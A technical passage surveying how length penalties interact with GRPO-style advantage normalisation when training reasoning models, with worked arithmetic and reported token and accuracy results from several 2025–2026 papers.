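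Without a length penalty, all four advantages would be zero. With any ordinary penalty, they range from −1.34 to +1.34, while a group with two correct and two wrong answers gets only +1 and −1. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, call this the "Normalization-Amplification Problem" and warn that it diverts training from hard problems to small savings in length. The division also enlarges other small differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing in this way makes updates noisier on prompts whose rewards vary little.

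Shortening answers usually does the least harm on problems the model already solves, but the push to shorten them does not weaken as the answers get shorter. Four correct answers of 100, 101, 102 and 103 tokens would get the same four advantages as much longer answers with evenly spaced lengths. Pressure to keep answers longer comes only from groups in which a short answer fails, and those are rare at first. If shortening lowers the success rate from 100% to 99%, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts still contain only correct answers. Training can therefore shorten answers past the length that is optimal for the chosen λ.

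Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared two strengths of a penalty that depends on how many standard deviations a correct answer's length lies from the group's average. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, training without a penalty gave answers of 5,788 tokens and an accuracy of 87.2%. A coefficient of 0.01 reduced these to 1,349 tokens and 76.0%, and a coefficient of 0.2 reduced them to 1,265 tokens and 60.5%. The twentyfold increase in the coefficient thus shortened answers by 6% and lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, both penalized models still wrote about 10,000 tokens.

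Li and colleagues blame the penalty's own division by the spread of lengths. When a model's answers to an easy problem are nearly the same length, one extra token counts as a large deviation. In their example, a model trained this way wrote one line of working for a question about rotating 7 + 2*i* by 90 degrees and answered −2*i* instead of −2 + 7*i*.

### When some answers are wrong

If all four answers are wrong, the linear penalty at λ = 0.0001 gives them rewards of −0.05, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.20. Subtracting the mean leaves the same differences as before, so the advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes short wrong answers more likely and long attempts less likely, even though a longer attempt might have produced the first success.

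The effect can be worse in a group with both correct and wrong answers. In a group of two with λ = 0.0003, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.20 and a wrong one of 500 tokens earns −0.15. The gap is only 0.05, but normalisation gives the wrong answer an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that, with two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. As λ rises past 1/3,500, or about 0.000286, the update therefore switches from favouring the correct answer at full strength to favouring the wrong one just as strongly.

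A correctness-conditioned penalty, which charges only correct answers for length, fixes some of this.

| Group | Linear penalty | Correctness-conditioned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct answers | Full push towards the shortest | The same |
| Four wrong answers | Full push towards the shortest | No push |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens; wrong, 500 | Wrong answer wins above λ = 0.000286 | Wrong answer wins above λ = 0.00025, unless a cap keeps the deduction below 1 |

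For the mixed pair, applying the penalty only to correct answers slightly worsens the problem, because the wrong answer no longer loses reward for its 500 tokens. The developer also has to limit the deduction, which Chang and colleagues do through the choice of coefficient. Their model wrote about 1,400 redundant tokens per response on average, so they kept the coefficient below 0.0006 per redundant token to leave the average correct answer with a positive reward. At 0.0005, one of the two values they tried, a correct answer with more than 2,000 redundant tokens would still score below a wrong one.

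Even with a limit, a long correct answer can get a negative advantage when shorter correct answers raise the group's mean. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six rollouts, three of them correct. A length penalty lowers the correct answers' rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest one's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. Li and colleagues show that no choice of coefficient prevents this when nearly all the rollouts are correct. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the long correct answers have to fall below the mean.

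Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, also found the opposite error, in which a wrong answer gets a positive advantage. They scored responses that ran past the maximum length −1 and ordinary wrong answers 0. If one wrong answer appears beside three overlong ones, the mean is −0.75 and the wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73. They fix both errors by clipping the advantages, raising every correct answer's to at least the smallest positive advantage in the group and capping every wrong answer's at zero. For the four correct answers above, clipping would give +1.34, +0.45, +0.45 and +0.45, which still favours the shortest but no longer directly discourages the longest.

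### Restoring the coefficient

The simplest way to make λ affect the advantages again is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Kassenaar and colleagues do. The four correct answers then get advantages between −0.075 and +0.075 at λ = 0.0001, and a tenth of that at λ = 0.00001.

Without division by the group's standard deviation, the shape of the length penalty also affects its strength. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, give correct answers a reward such as 1 + 4/√tokens. Under this formula, a 300-token answer earns 0.068 more than a 600-token one, but a 7,000-token answer earns only 0.008 more than a 10,000-token one, so the penalty weakens on problems that need long answers. In an all-correct group, GRPO's division would scale both differences up to a similar size. Ling and colleagues avoid this with leave-one-out advantages,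 which subtract the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing by the standard deviation.

They compared their penalty with one that standardises lengths within each group. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.7% on AIME 2024 with 9,056 tokens under their penalty, and 48.7% with 9,721 tokens under the standardised one. These are averages over three training runs, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems.

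Chang and colleagues keep the division by the standard deviation but avoid the problem by using DAPO, an algorithm that updates only on groups containing both correct and wrong answers. If half the answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and at λ = 0.00001 an extra 1,000 tokens lowers a correct answer's advantage by about 0.02, compared with 1.79 in the all-correct group above. The filter has to check correctness, because one that only looked for a standard deviation of zero would let all-correct groups through. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that such a group has a standard deviation of zero without a length term, but a length penalty makes it positive.

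This filter wastes the compute used to generate the discarded rollouts. It also removes the pressure to be brief on problems that the model always solves, where it could save tokens most safely. Mixed groups also explain why λ can matter even in ordinary GRPO. When Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 250 steps, a coefficient of 0.0002 gave 4.0% higher accuracy than 0.0005, but a 4.4% smaller reduction in length.

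### Dilution and difficulty

In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng and colleagues identify two faults in correctness-conditioned penalties under group-relative training. They call one of them dilution of the length baseline. If a share *p* of the rollouts is correct and the correct ones average *L̄*<sub>C</sub> tokens, a correct answer of *L* tokens has the following advantage before the division:

$$(1-p)-\lambda\,(L-p\,\bar L_C)$$

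Peng and colleagues argue that the formula should compare *L* with the average correct length, *L̄*<sub>C</sub>. It instead uses *p* × *L̄*<sub>C</sub>, which is lower, because wrong answers earn zero. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and each has 4,000 tokens. Both equal the average correct length, but the formula compares them with 0.25 × 4,000 = 1,000 tokens. At λ = 0.0001, this lowers the advantage of each from 0.75 to 0.45.

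The derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which undoes the dilution in this example. Both correct answers end up with an advantage of +1.73, as they would without a penalty. Dilution is therefore a bigger concern for methods that skip the division. It does not change how two correct answers in the same group compare, because they share a baseline.

The other fault they describe, difficulty–penalty mismatch, is that a fixed λ mild enough for hard problems is too weak for easy ones. GRPO's division can instead make the penalty too strong for easy problems, as in the example of the four correct answers. The experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that this happened when they trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and a linear penalty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model's answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy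 fell by 9.7 points. On the much harder AIME 2025, its accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

Their remedy, dynamic decoupled conditional advantage (DDCA), computes separate advantages for correctness and length. The correctness advantage is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the average of the other rollouts. Only correct answers have a length term. To compute it, DDCA expresses each correct answer's length in standard deviations from the mean length of the correct answers, then maps the result to a score between 0 and 1 that rises with length. It subtracts the average score of the other correct answers, multiplies the difference by *p* and a coefficient, and subtracts the result from the correctness advantage.

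Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, with 2,000 and 6,000 tokens. At a coefficient of 0.2, their advantages are about 0.88 and 0.83, both well above zero. The four correct answers from the start of this section get about +0.08, +0.03, −0.03 and −0.08, and doubling the coefficient doubles these values, so the method restores control over the strength of the penalty. But it still divides by the spread of lengths, so answers of 100 to 103 tokens would get the same values, and the penalty does not weaken as the answers become closer in length.

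Peng and colleagues tested DDCA on two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The table gives the accuracy and average number of tokens for one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| No length penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
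| GRPO, linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

DDCA saved almost as many tokens as the linear penalty and lost no accuracy compared with training without a penalty. On DeepScaleR, it cut the average token count from 4,522 to 3,095, and accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2%. The 60% saving on GSM8K that Peng and colleagues highlight comes from DeepScaleR. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the saving was 28%.

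Peng and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the factor *p*, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. This supports lighter penalties on hard problems, although the gap amounts to only one or two of the benchmark's 30 problems. Without the separate treatment of length, answers on the MATH benchmark averaged 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248, with about the same accuracy. They conclude that dilution weakens the pressure to be brief, but their derivation presents dilution as exaggerating the penalty. The experiment shows that separating the two advantages saved tokens, but not why it did.

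### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards for correctness and length and then normalises the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward within the group, multiplies each result by its weight, and then adds them. It then rescales the advantages over the whole batch to keep their size stable when a developer adds more rewards. *DLER* (2025) also normalises over the batch.

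In the earlier example, the correct answer has 4,000 tokens and the wrong one has 500. If answers of up to 2,000 tokens earn a length reward with a weight of 0.5, the correct answer earns 1 in total and the wrong one 0.5. GRPO gives them +1 and −1, as if the wrong answer had earned nothing. GDPO gives the correct answer +1 for correctness and −0.5 for length, a total of +0.5, and the wrong one −0.5. It then rescales these numbers in the same way for every prompt in the batch. When all the answers to a prompt are correct, only the length part remains, and its weight still counts under GDPO, whereas it cancels under GRPO.

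In the main test of length control, Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on competition mathematics, with 16 rollouts per problem and a length reward of 1 for responses of up to 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
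| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

All three models were more accurate after training with GDPO than with GRPO, and GDPO kept more responses within the limit, but the models still scored lower than before training. The two methods' scores were closer on easier benchmarks, and GRPO's were sometimes slightly higher. On MATH, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.1% with GRPO and 93.9% with GDPO.

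Separate normalisation did not make the weight a reliable control on response length either. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points under either method. Only lowering it to 0.25 clearly increased that share. Liu and colleagues explain that the length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward, so the models maximise it first at almost any weight. Both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

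Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME under GDPO, up from 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of its responses were over the limit. Under GRPO, it scored 53.3%, and 29.2% of responses were over the limit. Changing the reward's weight also had more predictable effects. The best result therefore needed both separate normalisation and a correctness condition.

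### Dividing the loss by response length

GRPO has another effect on length, even when λ = 0. In its original form, the algorithm averages the loss over each response's tokens before averaging over the group, so each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token's weight is −0.00116 in a 500-token answer but −0.000145 in a 4,000-token answer. The update therefore discourages the long answer's tokens only an eighth as strongly. Among correct answers, it encourages the tokens of short ones more strongly.

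Kassenaar and colleagues recount that Dr. GRPO stops dividing each response's loss by its length, because doing so favours long wrong answers. It also removes the division by the standard deviation. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, adopts DAPO's version so that long responses are not penalised too lightly. However, a 4,000-token response then has eight times the total weight of a 500-token one.

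Dividing by answer length also changes how the length penalty affects each token. In the group of four correct answers, each token of the 500-token answer gets a weight of +0.0027, and each token of the 2,000-token answer gets −0.0007. The update therefore encourages each token of the short answer about four times as strongly as it discourages each token of the long one.

### From one update to a whole run

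These calculations give the direction and relative size of a single update from a given group of rollouts. Each update changes the rollouts used in the next, and a habit learned on one problem can carry over to others, so the calculations cannot predict the length or accuracy of the finished model's responses.

In experiments, the arithmetic of dividing by the standard deviation predicted final results poorly. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, averaged 60% accuracy with the division and 85% without it, while a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 86% with it and 84% without it. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model of about one billion parameters was trained on GSM8K in runs of 80 steps. Removing both the division by the standard deviation and the division by response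 length raised accuracy from 52.6% to 52.9% in one run and 54.4% in another, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with rewards for correctness and format, removing the division by the standard deviation lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to zero.

Problems can also appear late in training. In the run with the 4,000-token limit, the smallest model trained with GRPO kept a nearly perfect length score throughout. After about 400 steps, its correctness began to fall and its longest responses became much longer, even though the advantage formula had not changed.

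## Training experiments that measure token count and accuracy

To measure the effects of a length penalty, researchers train a model with it, then count tokens and correct answers on test problems. Most compare the trained model with the one they started from, but this comparison cannot separate the effects of the penalty from those of practice on the task. A cleaner comparison uses a control trained on the same problems without the penalty.

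### An early reference design

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, ran that control. They started from two open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Their reward is a correctness-conditioned penalty:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} \times \left(1 - \alpha\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{L - \bar L_C}{\sigma_C}\right)\right)$$

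Here *L̄*<sub>C</sub> and σ<sub>C</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct rollouts for the same prompt, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90. The reward falls to 0.82 if the answer is two standard deviations longer than average and rises to 0.98 if it is two standard deviations shorter.

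Training used 3,200 mathematics problems with eight rollouts each and ran for 100 steps, which took about 20 hours on eight GPUs for the larger model. Arora and Zanette used leave-one-out advantages. When they also divided by the standard deviation, length and accuracy both fell sharply. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
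|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,626 | 93.3%, 4,044 | 55.7%, 13,173 |
| α = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 | 92.3%, 3,259 | 56.0%, 10,768 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

At α = 0.2, training reduces token use by an average of 55% across the three tests, with a 4.6% relative loss of accuracy. The largest reduction, 85%, is on GSM8K, where answers were already short. With equal numbers of problems from each test, total token use therefore falls by only 39%.

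In the control run, which had no length penalty (α = 0), answers still became about 15% shorter, which further reduces the saving attributable to the penalty. Arora and Zanette suggest that this happened because the original models had never been trained with reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. Compared with this control, α = 0.2 shortened answers by 48% on average and reduced accuracy by 3.5%.

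Doubling α to 0.4 reduced accuracy too much to justify the shorter answers. On MATH500, it removed another 13% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by five more points. Length fell very quickly in this run, and Arora and Zanette think the model had no time to adapt. The AIME scores are too noisy to rank the settings. Each score comes from ten answers to each of 30 problems, so a difference of two points is six answers.

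Two methods that need less training compute did worse. Arora and Zanette fine-tuned the same model on its own shortest correct answers, which cut MATH500 answers to 1,430 tokens but lowered accuracy to 78.2% on MATH500 and 20.0% on AIME. They also stopped the original model at 8,000 tokens, which gave 88.6% on MATH500, about the same as α = 0.2, but used 3,321 tokens instead of 1,978.

On GSM8K, the original smaller model scored 76.3% with 676 tokens. The control, trained without the length penalty, scored 85.8% with 1,283 tokens, and the model trained at α = 0.2 scored 79.5% with 296. Compared with the control, the penalty lowered accuracy by 6.3 points and token count by 77%. Without the control, the results would suggest that shorter answers had raised accuracy by about three points.

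### Charging some steps more than others

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to charge decisive steps less than repeated checks. Their method, SWAP, cuts the chain of thought into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, it measures how probable the model finds the known correct answer, and the increase in log-probability is the step's gain. If a response is longer than the median correct response in its group, SWAP calculates a total penalty

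$$P = \lambda \times \frac{L - L_{\text{median}}}{L_{\text{median}}}$$

and divides it among the steps in proportion to exp(−gain/τ), where τ controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose the median is 700 tokens and a response has 1,050, in three steps. With λ = 1, the total penalty is 0.5. If the first step has a gain of 1, the others have none and τ = 1, the first step loses 0.08 and each of the others loses 0.21. SWAP also rewards steps that raise the model's confidence above its previous peak, and applies all these step rewards only to correct answers.

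Li, Li and colleagues compared several versions of the length penalty on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The uniform version divides the same total penalty evenly among the steps, while the static version applies a fixed penalty to each step.

| Training | Average of five benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7%, 9,775 | 26.7%, 12,571 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5%, 5,726 | 32.5%, 8,027 |
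| Uniform penalty | 53.4%, 4,676 | 32.9%, 6,568 |
| SWAP | 53.4%, 3,486 | 33.9%, 4,915 |
| Static penalty | 49.1%, 2,250 | 25.2%, 3,264 |

SWAP reached the same average accuracy as the uniform penalty with 25% fewer tokens, which supports the idea that some steps matter less than others. The static penalty saved the most tokens but lost most of the benefit of training, especially on competition problems. Its accuracy was 2.0 points lower on MATH500 and 7.3 points lower on AIME 2024 than that of the version without a length penalty.

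The main claim for SWAP is that it uses 64% fewer tokens than the original model and scores 5.7 points higher. Training without a length penalty had already cut tokens by 41% and raised the score by 4.8 points. Adding the penalty cut the remaining tokens by 39% and raised the score by another 0.9 points. Even without the penalty, training put some pressure on the model to be brief, because it stopped every response at 12,000 tokens, and a response stopped before reaching its answer could not earn the reward for correctness. The original model's answers to AIME problems averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

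Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, adjusted the length penalty according to what each reasoning step does instead of how much it helps. A small text classifier labels each chunk of reasoning as setting out the problem's constraints, carrying out a calculation, changing approach, or some combination of these. The default version lowers the existing penalty by 10% on chunks labelled only as setting out constraints and raises it by 10% on chunks that repeat an earlier sentence exactly.

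This saved 3.1% of the tokens, from 7,188 to 6,963, with accuracy unchanged at 62.07%. The baseline method already used a token-level length penalty, so the 3.1% is only the additional saving from the refinement. Penalising repetition alone saved almost nothing. Chen and colleagues also show a response of 2,754 tokens to one olympiad problem beside the baseline's 9,559, but this example exaggerates the effect, since the averages over 16 attempts at that problem were 6,692 and 7,685.

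A classifier could in principle protect checks that correct an error while discouraging checks that confirm a right answer. The present classifier is not good enough to do this, since in a test on 585 chunks it found only 27 of the 62 that changed approach.

### Adjusting the coefficient during training

Li and colleagues compared LEASH, which adjusts λ to reach a target average length, with a fixed λ on four sets of competition problems.

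| Model and target | Original | Fixed λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

In the first two rows, the adaptive version was both shorter and more accurate than the fixed one. In the third, the two were nearly the same, and both lost more than five points of accuracy. Li and colleagues tried only one fixed λ for each row, the value at which the adaptive version started. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run, the adaptive λ rose for about the first 150 steps, so its penalty was stronger than the fixed one early in training. A larger fixed λ might have done as well.

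By about step 450 of that run, λ was close to zero, and responses on the training problems averaged around 2,000 tokens, half the target. LEASH penalises only responses above the target, so nothing pushed the average back up. On the test problems, the same model averaged 5,873 tokens. Even when a model meets its budget on the training problems, then, a developer cannot tell from that how many tokens it will use on harder ones.

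### Shortening, then recovery

The length of a training run can matter as much as the design of the penalty. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, used about 200,000 GPU-hours for their comparisons and saw the same two stages with four different rewards. First, responses to the training problems shortened quickly, from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Then length levelled off while accuracy kept changing, and often recovered. Stopping in the first stage would make the penalty look more harmful to accuracy than it is. Arora and Zanette trained for 100 steps, which may have been too few to show a recovery, but their set-up differs too much to be sure.

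The token limit used in testing also matters. Wu and colleagues tested each model with limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. A group-relative penalty taken from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best at 2,000 tokens because its answers fitted within the limit, but it did badly at 32,000. A gentler reward, which gave a bonus to correct answers below a target length, first lost accuracy at 32,000 tokens and then regained it. Testing only at 2,000 tokens would have favored the penalty that did more damage to long reasoning.

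Wu and colleagues got their best trade-off between token count and accuracy from the simplest method, truncation, when they stopped training rollouts at the target length. They had earlier let rollouts run to 16,000 tokens and given no reward to any longer than 4,000. Stopping at 4,000 gave better results and avoided generating tokens that could not earn a reward.

Wu and colleagues then trained six of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with versions of this recipe and tested them on AIME 2025. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 13.3% to 24.6% while its answers shrank from 14,900 tokens to 8,900. The largest, with 30 billion, stayed at 60.8% while its answers shrank from 6,900 tokens to 5,100. Pass@8 fell by one or two problems out of 30 for three of the models, including the largest. The reported results come from checkpoints between training steps 100 and 1,440, depending on the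 model. If Wu and colleagues chose those checkpoints by their AIME scores, the results are somewhat inflated.

### The savings side by side

The table uses plain averages over each experiment's benchmarks, so long answers count for more than in the 55% figure above. The last column gives the change relative to the same training without a length penalty.

| Penalty | Base model | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy | Relative to the control |
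|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-conditioned, α = 0.2 | DeepSeek 7B | −39% | −3.7 points | −30%, −3.2 points |
| Correctness-conditioned, α = 0.2 | DeepSeek 1.5B | −41% | −0.8 | −27%, −3.4 |
| SWAP | DeepSeek 1.5B | −64% | +5.7 | −39%, +0.9 |
| SWAP | DeepSeek 7B | −51% | +2.6 | No control |
| LEASH, target 4,000 | DeepSeek 1.5B | −63% | +0.8 | No control |
| LEASH, target 12,000 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −26% | −1.0 | No control |
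| LEASH, target 8,000 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −38% | −5.5 | No control |
| Truncation at 16,000 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −23% | +0.4 | No control |
| Truncation at 8,000 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | −26% | 0.0 | No control |
| Phase-conditioned | DeepSeek 1.5B | −3%, relative to another penalty | 0.0 | No control |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the benchmarks and the amount of training differ. But the reductions in token count since 2025 are larger for a given loss of accuracy, and the comparison of SWAP with the uniform penalty shows that better penalties account for at least part of this improvement.

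The weakest models in the table had the most impressive results. They had the most to learn from more training on mathematics, and their original answers were very long. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already solved three-quarters of the problems, lost accuracy under LEASH even when it saved only 26% of its tokens. Savings measured on a 1.5-billion-parameter model are therefore a poor predictor of what a strong model can save.

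### When accuracy collapses

A linear penalty can be strong enough that the objective prefers a model that doesn't reason at all. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, report accuracy and length for two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. One wrote out its reasoning, in 78 tokens on average, and solved 53.5% of GSM8K. The other answered immediately and solved 21.2%. Neither had a length penalty, but it is easy to work out how one would rank them, counting only the reasoning tokens. At λ = 0.005,

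$$0.535 - 0.005 \times 78 \approx 0.145 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.212 - 0.005 \times 0 = 0.212$$

so the version that answers immediately has the higher penalised reward. It does so at any λ above about 0.0041. A training run that moved from the first policy to the second would lose 32 points of accuracy while its reward rose by almost half. The optimiser would be working correctly, and the fault would lie in the coefficient.

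A coefficient of 0.005 is 50 times the 0.0001 used in the earlier examples, but these responses are also about 50 times shorter than a 4,000-token answer. The threshold depends on the model too. For Qwen3-4B, the same two kinds of fine-tuning gave 82.2% accuracy with 85 tokens and 38.4% with none, which puts the threshold at about 0.0051. At λ = 0.005, the version that reasons therefore still has the higher reward, 0.396 compared with 0.384.

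Response length can also collapse when only correct answers receive a reward. Wu and colleagues divided their training problems into those the model solved in more than half of eight attempts and the rest. Training on only the easier problems was stable and matched the AIME 2025 accuracy of training on all the problems. When they trained on only the harder problems, responses became very short and accuracy fell on several benchmarks. In one example, the model had stopped double-checking its answer.

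Wu and colleagues blame the small number of correct answers within the length limit. If one rollout in four succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73, about three times the 0.58 that each success gets when three in four succeed. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces the few short solutions that work, and the model may learn their brevity more readily than their reasoning.

The results also depended on which failures the update included. In another run, Wu and colleagues left out all wrong answers. The model then learned only from short correct answers, which earned 1, and long correct answers, which earned 0, so nothing in training discouraged short wrong answers. After about 400 steps, it had stopped reasoning. When they instead left out the overlong correct answers, so that training did not penalize them, accuracy was higher and responses were somewhat longer.

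*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) also reports a collapse under an explicit length penalty, and proposes giving several problems one shared token budget instead, so that the reward needs no length term. For example, if four problems share 8,000 tokens and three of them are easy, using 2,500 tokens on each easy problem leaves 500 for the hard one, while using 1,000 on each leaves 5,000. Shorter reasoning increases the reward only by leaving tokens for another correct answer, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to cut necessary reasoning when tokens remain. The developer still has to choose a large enough budget.

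### Were the removed tokens redundant?

In Arora and Zanette's experiment, shortening the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K answers from the control's 1,346 tokens to 943 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and shortening them to 249 lowered it by 4.7. Papers on length penalties often describe the removed text as redundant, which fits nearly all of the first 400 tokens cut here but not all of the next 700.

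*When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that accuracy first rises and then falls as the chain of thought lengthens. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every added step is another chance to make a mistake. The best length is longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models.

A simple calculation gives the same shape. Suppose a model divides a problem into *N* steps. Each step has a probability of *d*/*N* of being too difficult, where *d* is the problem's difficulty for this model, and a separate 1% chance of a slip. Then

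$$\text{accuracy} = \left[\left(1 - \frac{d}{N}\right) \times 0.99\right]^N$$

With difficulty *d* = 0.5, accuracy is 50% with one step, 56% with four and 49% with twenty. With *d* = 1, it is 30% with four steps, 32% with eight and 29% with twenty. Doubling the difficulty doubles the best number of steps from four to eight. If every problem were half as difficult for a model, its best number of steps would also halve.

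A penalty can therefore raise accuracy if answers are longer than the length at which accuracy peaks, and lower it if they are not. Cutting answers from eight steps to four would help on the first problem and hurt on the second. A coefficient chosen for a weak model may also be wrong for its successor, though the error is in the safer direction because the stronger model can solve the same problems with shorter answers. That advantage disappears if customers start giving it harder problems.

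Li, Li and colleagues found that most steps in a chain of thought barely changed the model's confidence in the correct answer, and that only 4% had a gain above 0.5. But steps with low gain are not necessarily redundant. Ruling out a wrong approach may not immediately make the correct answer more probable, even if the model could not have found the solution without doing so.

In the LEASH experiments, Li and colleagues counted words that signal particular kinds of reasoning. On AIME problems, expressions of rethinking such as "wait" and "recheck" fell from 9.4 per response to 3.7, which they describe as a reduction in excessive self-checking. But responses also shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, so the rate of rethinking rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60 per thousand tokens. The model therefore did not cut checking more than the rest of its response. It cut explicit planning slightly more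 than checking, with words such as "first" and "step" falling from 1.8 per thousand tokens to 1.5.

The effect of shortening on accuracy can depend heavily on which tokens are removed. Xie and colleagues trained models to replace short spans of written reasoning with single hidden vectors. When they compressed randomly chosen spans of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, accuracy on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they left all numbers in place, accuracy fell only to 51.8%. This comparison exaggerates the value of keeping the numbers, because random compression kept about 30% of the original length, while compression that spared the numbers kept about 80%.

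A related experiment on a small Llama model compared a reward for accuracy alone with one that also pushed the model to keep most of its reasoning in hidden vectors. Accuracy was about 64% with both rewards, but the reasoning took 24 positions on average with the first and 12 with the second. The model therefore did not need half of the positions it used under the accuracy reward. However, some of the computation had moved into vectors that nobody can read, so shorter text does not necessarily mean that the model had dropped the steps.

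### Outside mathematics

These experiments train models on mathematics, but responses also become shorter on other tasks. Wu and colleagues found this when they tested their mathematics-trained models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The Kimi penalty again did best under the 2,000-token limit, and the penalties differed little at higher limits. A developer who wants short responses in mathematics and thorough ones in programming would therefore need to include both in training.

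Li and colleagues tested LEASH on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The Qwen model with the 8,000-token target used 30% fewer tokens than the original model and scored 69.3% instead of 69.9%. The same model lost 5.5 points on competition mathematics. Many GPQA and MMLU-Pro questions may depend more on knowledge than on long derivations, so the penalty would reduce accuracy less.

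The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on GPQA rose from 17.2% to 22.7%, with 64% fewer tokens. Both scores are below the 25% or so that guessing would get, since GPQA offers four choices per question. This suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Shorter responses may have fixed some of those failures without making the model any better at science.

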